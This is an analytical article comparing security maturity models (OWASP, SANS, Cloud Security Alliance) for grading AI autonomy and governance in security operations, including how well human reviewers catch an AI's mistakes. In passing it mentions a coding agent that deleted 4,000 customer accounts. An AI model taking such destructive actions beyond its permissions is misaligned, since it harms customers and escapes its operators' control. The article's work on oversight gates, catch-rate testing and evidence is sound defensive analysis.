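Even a scale with good conditions loses information when a company gives itself a single grade. Suppose a company handles four kinds of action at the following levels from Mohsin and colleagues.

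| Action | Oversight | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Close a harmless alert | The AI acts alone and analysts audit a sample | 4 |
| Isolate an office laptop | The AI acts while an analyst supervises | 3 |
| Isolate a domain controller | The AI proposes and an analyst approves | 2 |
| Change a detection rule | The AI suggests and an engineer writes the rule | 1 |

The average level is 2.5. It would still be 2.5 if the company swapped the first and third rows, so that analysts approved every closed alert and the AI isolated domain controllers alone. But analysts would then spend their days approving closures, and one wrong verdict could stop everyone from signing in. Reporting the highest or lowest level wouldn't reveal the change either.

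Reavis asks whether one system should have a single level or several, since it might belong at Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others. Some models already divide the work. Darktrace describes separate progress in risk management, the SOC and incident response. The *Detection Engineering AI Maturity Framework*, by a practitioner, scores four steps of detection work separately: finding ideas for detections, writing them, testing them and tuning them. Separate scores are more useful than one overall score, but a single score for incident response would still cover both the laptop and the domain controller.

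A company would learn more from keeping the table itself and adding a row for each important action. Each row could list the AI's measured error rate, the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and the date of the last test. The company could then change one row without changing the others.

Separate rows also help when conditions change. Reavis suggests that an AI could drop automatically from Level 3 to Level 1 if it behaves abnormally or a security incident is under way. If the AI is behaving abnormally, it makes sense to drop every action to Level 1. During an attack, though, a blanket drop would make every laptop isolation wait for approval when delay would do the most harm. The company could keep those isolations automatic and have analysts approve the closure of any alert connected with the attack.

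## Maturity models that grade how AI is governed

Autonomy scales rank what an AI does alone, while other maturity models grade the organisation around the AI, including its policies, records and staff. In *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)*, Cycode, which sells code-security tools, lists five such models published between August 2025 and June 2026 by training organisations, industry bodies and a university institute.

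A company can use these models to check whether it knows which AI agents it runs and who is responsible for each, but they are much less useful for checking whether its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes.

### What the models grade

The oldest model is the AI Maturity Assessment from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. Tripwire, part of the security vendor Fortra, says OWASP adapted it from an earlier model for secure software. It grades the security, trustworthiness and legal compliance of an organisation's AI systems in eight domains: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each domain has three levels, from ad hoc awareness to fully integrated practices that the organisation keeps improving.

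An organisation can score itself with a short questionnaire or go through a detailed audit of its evidence, so two organisations rated Level 2 may have done very different amounts of work to support that rating.

None of the eight domains is devoted to human review of the AI's output. Verification covers testing, validation and architecture reviews, in which people examine how a system works. These could reveal that an AI tends to miss a certain kind of attack, but they don't check whether it was right to close a particular alert. An audit of closed alerts would probably belong under operations, which includes monitoring.

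The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) grades the security programme that protects a company's AI. It has five levels and 12 categories, such as governance, identity, model security and incident response. Each category has one to three control objectives at every level from 2 to 5. Level 1 has none because a company at that level has no AI security capabilities to measure. A companion document lists the evidence an assessor should examine for each objective, such as logs, configurations, training records and decision documents.

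The Alliance deliberately leaves out how well the security team uses AI, calling that "a different model for a different day". This leaves a large gap for AI that triages alerts. A company could presumably still use the AISMM to check whether such an AI has its own credentials and whether the company logs its actions, as for any other AI system. But the model would not cover how many attacks the AI misses or whether analysts re-examine the alerts it closes. Coding agents get more attention, since one category covers AI-supported development and the software supply chain.

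The AISMM includes human approval in its application security category, which lists "human-in-the-loop enforcement" alongside guardrails and restrictions on the tools an AI can use. The category covers applications that contain AI, such as a customer service agent that issues refunds. The word "enforcement" suggests that software holds the refund until a person approves it, which would be a review gate. An assessor could confirm from the configuration that the gate exists, but not that the person reads the requests.

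SANS made the opposite choice about the security team's own AI. Its AI Security Maturity Model includes the pillars "Protect" (securing AI systems), "Govern" (policy and oversight) and "Utilize" (using AI to detect, investigate and respond to attacks). In Strike Graph's *An AI Security Maturity Model for CISOs, with Chris Cochran (SANS)* (2026), the model's author says that about half the security leaders at his discussion dinners still call themselves AI sceptics. He included "Utilize" because he thinks defenders need to use a technology that attackers already use.

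In June 2026, OWASP added a second model, which compares the type of AI agent with how well the organisation governs it. The same week, the consultancy Accenture and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute released their AI Adoption Maturity Model. According to Cycode, it has eight dimensions, one of which is risk and governance.

### How SANS turns 15 answers into a stage

Cochran's *SANS AI Security Maturity Model eBook* (2026) defines five stages: Unaware/Ad Hoc, Reactive/Policy-Emerging, Defined/Risk-Informed, Managed/Integrated and Optimizing/Adaptive. SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026) is an online version with five questions for each of three pillars. The user scores each answer from 0 to 5, and the tool takes a weighted average of the pillar scores.

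The weights depend on the industry. By default, Protect and Govern count for 35% each and Utilize for 30%. Govern rises to 40% for government and defence organisations and 45% for education and research organisations.

Suppose a delivery company scores 4 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 2 for Govern. With the default weights, its average is

0.35 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.35 × 2 = 3.6

Two rules then limit the result. Under the Governance Floor Rule, the overall stage can't be more than one above the Govern stage. Under the Minimum Pillar Rule, it can't be more than one above the lowest pillar score. Govern is the lowest pillar here, so both rules cap the company at Stage 3. The cap lowers the result from Stage 4 to Stage 3 if the tool rounds 3.6 to the nearest stage, but has no effect if the tool rounds down.

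The Governance Floor Rule is redundant. The lowest pillar score can never be higher than the Govern score, so a company that satisfies the Minimum Pillar Rule also satisfies the governance rule. Rounding doesn't change this. The eBook's summary describes the two limits the same way, so the redundancy doesn't seem to be a slip in the online tool. A weak Govern score limits the result exactly as much as a weak score in either of the other pillars. Govern would have a special role if the overall stage couldn't exceed the Govern stage at all, which would put the delivery company at Stage 2.

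Oddly, that can lower the rating of companies that are cautious about using AI in security work. Suppose a bank scores 4 for both Protect and Govern but has decided not to use AI in its SOC. It scores 0 each for AI in detection, triage and threat hunting, 2 for its team's AI skills and 3 for how it checks vendors' claims. If a pillar's score is the average of its five answers, the bank gets 1 for Utilize. Its weighted average is 3.1, but the Minimum Pillar Rule holds it at Stage 2.

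The bank could reach Stage 3 by switching on its vendors' AI features without testing them. The SANS Institute gives 2 points for detection features that are "enabled at defaults; not tuned or validated", and similar scores for untuned automation and basic enrichment. The bank's Utilize score would rise to 2.2, and the cap on its stage would rise to Stage 3. This scoring conflicts with the model's "Principle of Least Agency", under which a company should confirm that an agent needs autonomy before deciding what permissions to give it. In the Strike Graph interview, Cochran says that some questions may not apply to an organisation and that users can change the scoring. The bank could drop those questions, but then it could not compare its stage with those of other organisations.

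SANS also tells users to score a practice no higher than 2 if they can describe it but can't point to a document, policy or metric. A company with no evidence for anything therefore can't get past Stage 2. If it lacks evidence only for its governance, it can still reach Stage 3.

Because of the cap, a score of 2 can mean either that a company does little or that it does a lot without writing it down. SANS Institute (2026) says that a 30-person company with a documented Stage 2 is more secure than a large enterprise that claims Stage 3 without proof. That may often be true, but under the evidence rule both would score 2, and a reader couldn't tell from the scores which was more secure.

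### OWASP's grid of agents and governance

OWASP's second model, the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, appeared in its report *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, now at version 2.01. It places each agent on a grid according to the agent's type and the maturity of the organisation's governance. A green cell means the governance is adequate for the agent, yellow means the security team may not have full oversight, and red means the governance falls short.

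Sources differ on the grid's size. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) lists six types of agent and four levels of governance, while Cycode counts nine types and five levels, or 45 cells. Cycode's count is probably right for the full grid, because the magazine also says that the types extend to multi-agent and federated systems, which none of its six covers.

| Type | OWASP's description, shortened | Example in security work |
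|---|---|---|
| AT0 | AI that staff use without approval | An analyst pastes an alert into a public chatbot |
| AT1 | An assistant the vendor fully controls | A button in the SIEM that summarises an alert |
| AT2 | An AI platform that uses the company's data but can't run arbitrary code | An agent that triages reported phishing |
| AT3 | An agent that an employee sets up without writing code | An analyst's agent that looks up addresses and opens tickets |
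| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code | A coding agent that fixes and tests software |
| AT5 | An agent the company built itself | A SOC's own investigation assistant |

On the other axis, at Level 0, nobody has recognised the particular risks of agents. At Level 1, the organisation runs pilots without defined limits on what the agents may decide. At Level 2, it has formal policies and a named owner, and a person must approve high-impact decisions, but monitoring is only periodic. At Level 3, it adjusts oversight to the risk of each task, watches agents on live dashboards and can pause them with a kill switch. Cycode counts five levels, and the fifth is probably the "adaptive automated enforcement" that the magazine puts at the top of the scale.

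Suppose the online shop from the earlier example has governance at Level 2. It uses a phishing triage agent like Microsoft's and the coding agent that deleted 4,000 customer accounts. The triage agent is AT2 and the coding agent is AT4, so they fall in different cells even though the same people govern both. Cycode reports that a few combinations on the grid are off limits below governance Level 3. It doesn't list them, but an agent that can run commands against a live database is a reasonable candidate.

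If the governance isn't good enough for an agent, OWASP suggests either adding controls designed for agents or reducing the agent's permissions and autonomy. The shop could remove the coding agent's access to the live database. The agent would still be AT4, because it still writes and runs code, but it could no longer delete customers' accounts. The shop therefore has to look at what the agent can access as well as its position on the grid.

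The type can also be a poor guide to risk. The university's SOC assistant could only read data, yet it would be AT5 because researchers at the university built it. A vendor's agent that can isolate domain controllers could be AT2 if it uses fixed commands and can't run arbitrary code. A company that looked only at the type would watch the read-only assistant more closely than the agent that could stop everyone from signing in.

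The shop's triage agent also shows a weakness in the wording of Level 2. An analyst approves every deletion, but the agent closes reports it judges to be false alarms without approval. The shop still meets the Level 2 requirement if it doesn't count closing an alert as a high-impact decision, and most companies probably wouldn't. Moving to Level 3 would only partly help. A live dashboard would show if the share of reports the agent closed jumped from 90% to 97% in a week, but it would look normal if the agent had been missing the same kind of phishing since its first day.

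Still, the grid has an advantage over a single grade for the whole company because it makes the company consider each agent separately. Ariel Fogel, who helped lead the report and works for the vendor Pillar Security, told Infosecurity Europe that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them. He advised, "Don't operate in the red cells." The shop can follow that advice for its coding agent without changing the triage agent.

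### What the models ask about human review

| Model | Where a person must approve | How many errors reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Maturity Assessment | Not one of its eight domains | Not one of its eight domains |
| SANS | No question | No question |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Covers enforcement of approval in AI applications | Leaves out the security team's own AI |
| OWASP's grid | High-impact decisions, from Level 2 | Not in the level descriptions |

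SANS comes close to grading human review of AI output in several places. Its question on agents' identities gives 3 points if every agent has its own credentials, limited access and a documented human owner. Knowing the owner is useful when something goes wrong, because someone has to decide whether to switch the agent off. But the owner may never review the agent's output.

Another question is whether the company can produce an audit trail linking a person's authorisation to the agent's action. In Anthropic's study, such a trail would have recorded an approval every time a tester let a dangerous command through. Investigators need to know who approved each action, but the trail can be complete even if the company's analysts approve everything.

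A company scores higher on the triage and response question when its AI does more alone. AI-assisted triage with automated playbooks for common cases earns 3 points, and autonomous response "for validated scenarios" earns 4. A company earns 5 when its AI agents may carry out "Level 1 remediation", presumably the simplest repairs, and its infrastructure can repair itself. The question is a short autonomy scale inside a governance model, and it has the usual weakness of treating less review as progress.

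A definition of "validated" could correct this. An auditor could insist that a scenario counts as validated only after the company has measured the AI's error rate on it and found the rate low enough. SANS Institute doesn't say what validation involves, so a successful vendor demonstration might also count.

Moving from 3 to 5 on this question has little effect on the overall score. If a pillar's score is the average of its answers, the change adds 0.4 to Utilize and 0.12 to the weighted average. Few companies would remove a review gate for that gain, though one near the boundary between two stages might be tempted to.

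SANS comes closest to measuring a catch rate in its question on staff training. A company scores 4 points if it measures whether the training works and its staff "reliably" report AI anomalies. A SOC could support that claim by inserting wrong verdicts among real ones and counting how many its analysts report. But the question covers the whole workforce, so a company could also support the claim by quizzing staff outside the SOC, such as the sales department.

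SANS treats human review more seriously in its training material than in its questionnaire. Lee's *Own AI Securely with SANS* describes a SOC job in which a person coordinates AI agents and remains "the human in the loop, verifying findings". The questionnaire doesn't cover whether anyone does this job or how well.

Cochran also divides AI incidents in a way that could hide a SOC's mistakes. The security team owns incidents such as data theft and attacks on the model, while the legal or risk team owns safety and reliability incidents, including hallucinations, where an AI makes things up. If the SOC's AI invents a reason to close an alert and an intruder gets in, the incident fits both categories. The SOC should record such an incident as its own whichever team leads the response, because its analysts have to change how they check the AI.

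### Self-reported scores and the evidence behind them

Cycode's main objection to these models is that companies mostly score themselves. It argues that self-reporting works badly for AI because a company must first report how much of its AI it can see. In survey data it cites, 90% of organisations said they could see their AI use, while 59% confirmed or suspected that staff were using AI without approval.

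If both figures come from the same respondents, at least 49% gave both answers. Both can be true, although Cycode treats them as contradictory, because a company that monitors its network well is more likely to discover unapproved AI. A claim of good visibility is harder to reconcile with only suspecting that unapproved AI is in use. In Cycode's own survey, all 400 organisations had AI-generated code but only 19% claimed complete visibility into their use of AI, which suggests that many respondents will admit to gaps when the question is precise.

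Cycode also says that code review has stopped working as a sign of maturity. The share of changes that someone reviewed is indeed a weak sign, because it doesn't measure how many faults the reviewers found. Cycode cites a New Relic survey in which 94% of technology leaders rated AI-written code as better than human code at review, yet 82% reported a production failure linked to AI-written code in the previous six months. The survey doesn't show that review itself has stopped working, because a company that merges thousands of changes can have one failure even if its reviewers caught hundreds of faults, and human-written code causes failures too.

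Cycode's remedy is to back every claim with an artifact, such as a log or an exported list, that a named person can produce within one business day. If there is no artifact, the company leaves the score blank. The suggested artifacts include an inventory of AI components and a record of which commits came from agents. Cycode's product generates both, but the rule is still good, and a company could follow it without buying anything.

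The models' evidence rules address part of the criticism. SANS caps the score for undocumented claims, and the Alliance tells assessors what to look at. However, nobody enforces the SANS cap when a company scores itself. SANS says the questionnaire takes about ten minutes, or 40 seconds a question, which is hardly long enough to find a document and check that it is current. The Alliance suggests a 30-minute self-assessment as a first step, followed by an evidence-based assessment against the control objectives.

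*The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* (Saleme, 2026) makes a related criticism of OWASP's grid. Two organisations can place themselves in the same cell at governance Level 3, even if one relies on the word of its own testers and the other has had an independent assessment with published evidence. Saleme compares this with SOC 2, a common audit of service companies ("SOC" here doesn't mean security operations centre). A Type I report describes controls as the company designed them, while a Type II report tests whether they worked over a period of time.

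Saleme wants a third axis for the kind of evidence, with a limit on the claims each kind can support. He takes the idea from tests of payment systems for AI agents. A tester who sees a system refuse one suspicious request on arrival can report that refusal, but she can't claim that the system enforces a spending limit, because she hasn't watched what happens when the money moves.

The same approach works well for a review gate, here one in front of server isolations.

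| Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|
| A policy that an analyst must approve every isolation | The company has a rule |
| A test in which the software held an isolation until someone approved it | The AI can't skip the gate |
| A log of approvals and refusals | People respond to the requests |
| Results from wrong isolations inserted among real ones | Analysts catch a certain share of mistakes |

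Under the SANS rule, a policy counts as documented evidence, so the policy alone may be enough for a score above 2, even though it doesn't show what analysts do in practice.

Hiring an independent assessor doesn't solve this by itself. An assessor who reads the policy and confirms it exists has learned less about the gate than a team that inserted 40 errors and counted how many the analysts rejected. An assessor is most useful for checking how the team ran that test, for example whether the errors were realistic and whether someone warned the analysts beforehand. A 30-person company might not be able to afford an assessor, but it could run the test.

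Saleme expected the EU AI Act to force companies to demonstrate their oversight from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed those duties. For now, pressure for better evidence will have to come mainly from customers, insurers and the companies themselves.

### Whether a higher stage means fewer failures

There seems to be no published test of whether organisations at higher stages of any of these models have fewer AI incidents. Cochran says that practitioners validated the SANS model through field assessments and that a panel reviewed it, including contributors from OWASP's AI Exchange, Microsoft and the Cloud Security Alliance. The summary doesn't give the number of assessments or their results. Field assessments can show whether people understand the questions and find their scores believable, but someone would have to follow companies at both Stage 2 and Stage 4 to learn whether those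 at Stage 4 make fewer harmful mistakes.

The most important part of the Alliance's model, the control objectives that determine a company's level, has had less scrutiny than its overall structure. *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (Mogull, 2026) reports that the structure drew more than 600 public comments, many of which led to changes. The Alliance released the control objectives before they had been through public review. Mogull, the Alliance's chief analyst, acknowledges this and asks users to report objectives that are too strict or too lax.

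The Alliance says it chose objectives that distinguish one level from the next. Each comes with a reason for thinking that a company that meets it probably has the wider abilities of that level. Researchers could test these reasons by assessing a few dozen companies in full and checking whether the chosen objectives predict the rest of the results. Hundreds of organisations have used the Alliance's similar model for cloud security, which suggests they find the structure helpful but isn't evidence that the levels predict anything.

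Three of the four models came out in May or June 2026, so it is early to expect such results. Even with more time, counting incidents would be a poor test. Suppose the AIs at two companies each make 40 harmful mistakes a year. One company audits carefully and finds 30, while the other finds four, so the careful company appears to have more than seven times as many incidents. SANS gives 4 points to companies that track how quickly they detect and resolve AI incidents, so high scorers may well report more incidents than low scorers with the same problems.

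A fairer study would give the same set of wrong verdicts and proposals to reviewers at companies in different stages and compare how many they caught. If reviewers at Stage 4 caught no more than those at Stage 2, a company's stage would be a poor measure of how well its people review AI output, though it might still predict other things, such as how quickly the company can cut off a hijacked agent.

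Until someone does this, the models are more useful as lists of work to do than as measurements. A SOC can't audit an AI agent it doesn't know about, and an analyst can't reconstruct a wrong decision without logs. SANS and the Cloud Security Alliance both warn against treating the top level as everyone's goal. The Alliance thinks Level 3 or 4 is reasonable for many enterprises in the categories it considers most basic, and says very few organisations should try to reach Level 5 in every category.

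### Two insurers at Stage 3

In a hypothetical case, two insurance companies use the same AI in their SOCs and give the same answers to the SANS questions. Both score 3 for Protect, 4 for Utilize and 3 for Govern, an average of 3.3, which puts them at Stage 3. Both have an inventory of agents, an owner for each agent and a policy that an analyst must approve every server isolation.

At the first insurer, the analyst on call gets the AI's summary on her phone and usually approves its request within seconds. At the second, the request opens next to the original logs, and the company has tested its analysts by inserting errors. In a year, each AI proposes ten wrong server isolations and wrongly closes 100 alerts about real attacks. The second insurer rechecks a random tenth of all closed alerts, and its auditors recognise 70% of the errors they see.

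| | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| SANS stage | 3 | 3 |
| Catch rate for wrong isolations | 20% | 80% |
| Wrong isolations that go ahead | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Closed alerts that people recheck | None | 10% |
| Wrongly closed attacks that audits find | None | About 7 of 100 |

Seven of 100 is a poor result for stopping attacks, but it is enough to show the second insurer that its AI has a problem. The first insurer has no such warning. It has never measured its catch rate, so it doesn't know that the rate is 20%. It can still produce a complete audit trail for each of its eight wrong isolations, including the approving analyst's name.

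The other models wouldn't reliably distinguish the two companies either. Both companies could claim Level 2 on OWASP's grid because both require approval for high-impact decisions. The Alliance's model excludes most of the difference because it concerns the security team's own AI. An auditor doing a detailed audit under OWASP's older model might find the difference if they asked about it.

The second insurer could add its own measure, since the Alliance lets users replace objectives with others that represent the same level. The Alliance wants objectives to be specific, measurable and, where timing matters, tied to a date. An objective for this gate might read, "By the end of June, analysts refuse at least 70% of wrong server isolations in a test with at least 40 inserted cases." The test records would be the evidence. A customer comparing the two insurers could ask both for these records,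 and the first would have to run the test before it could provide them.
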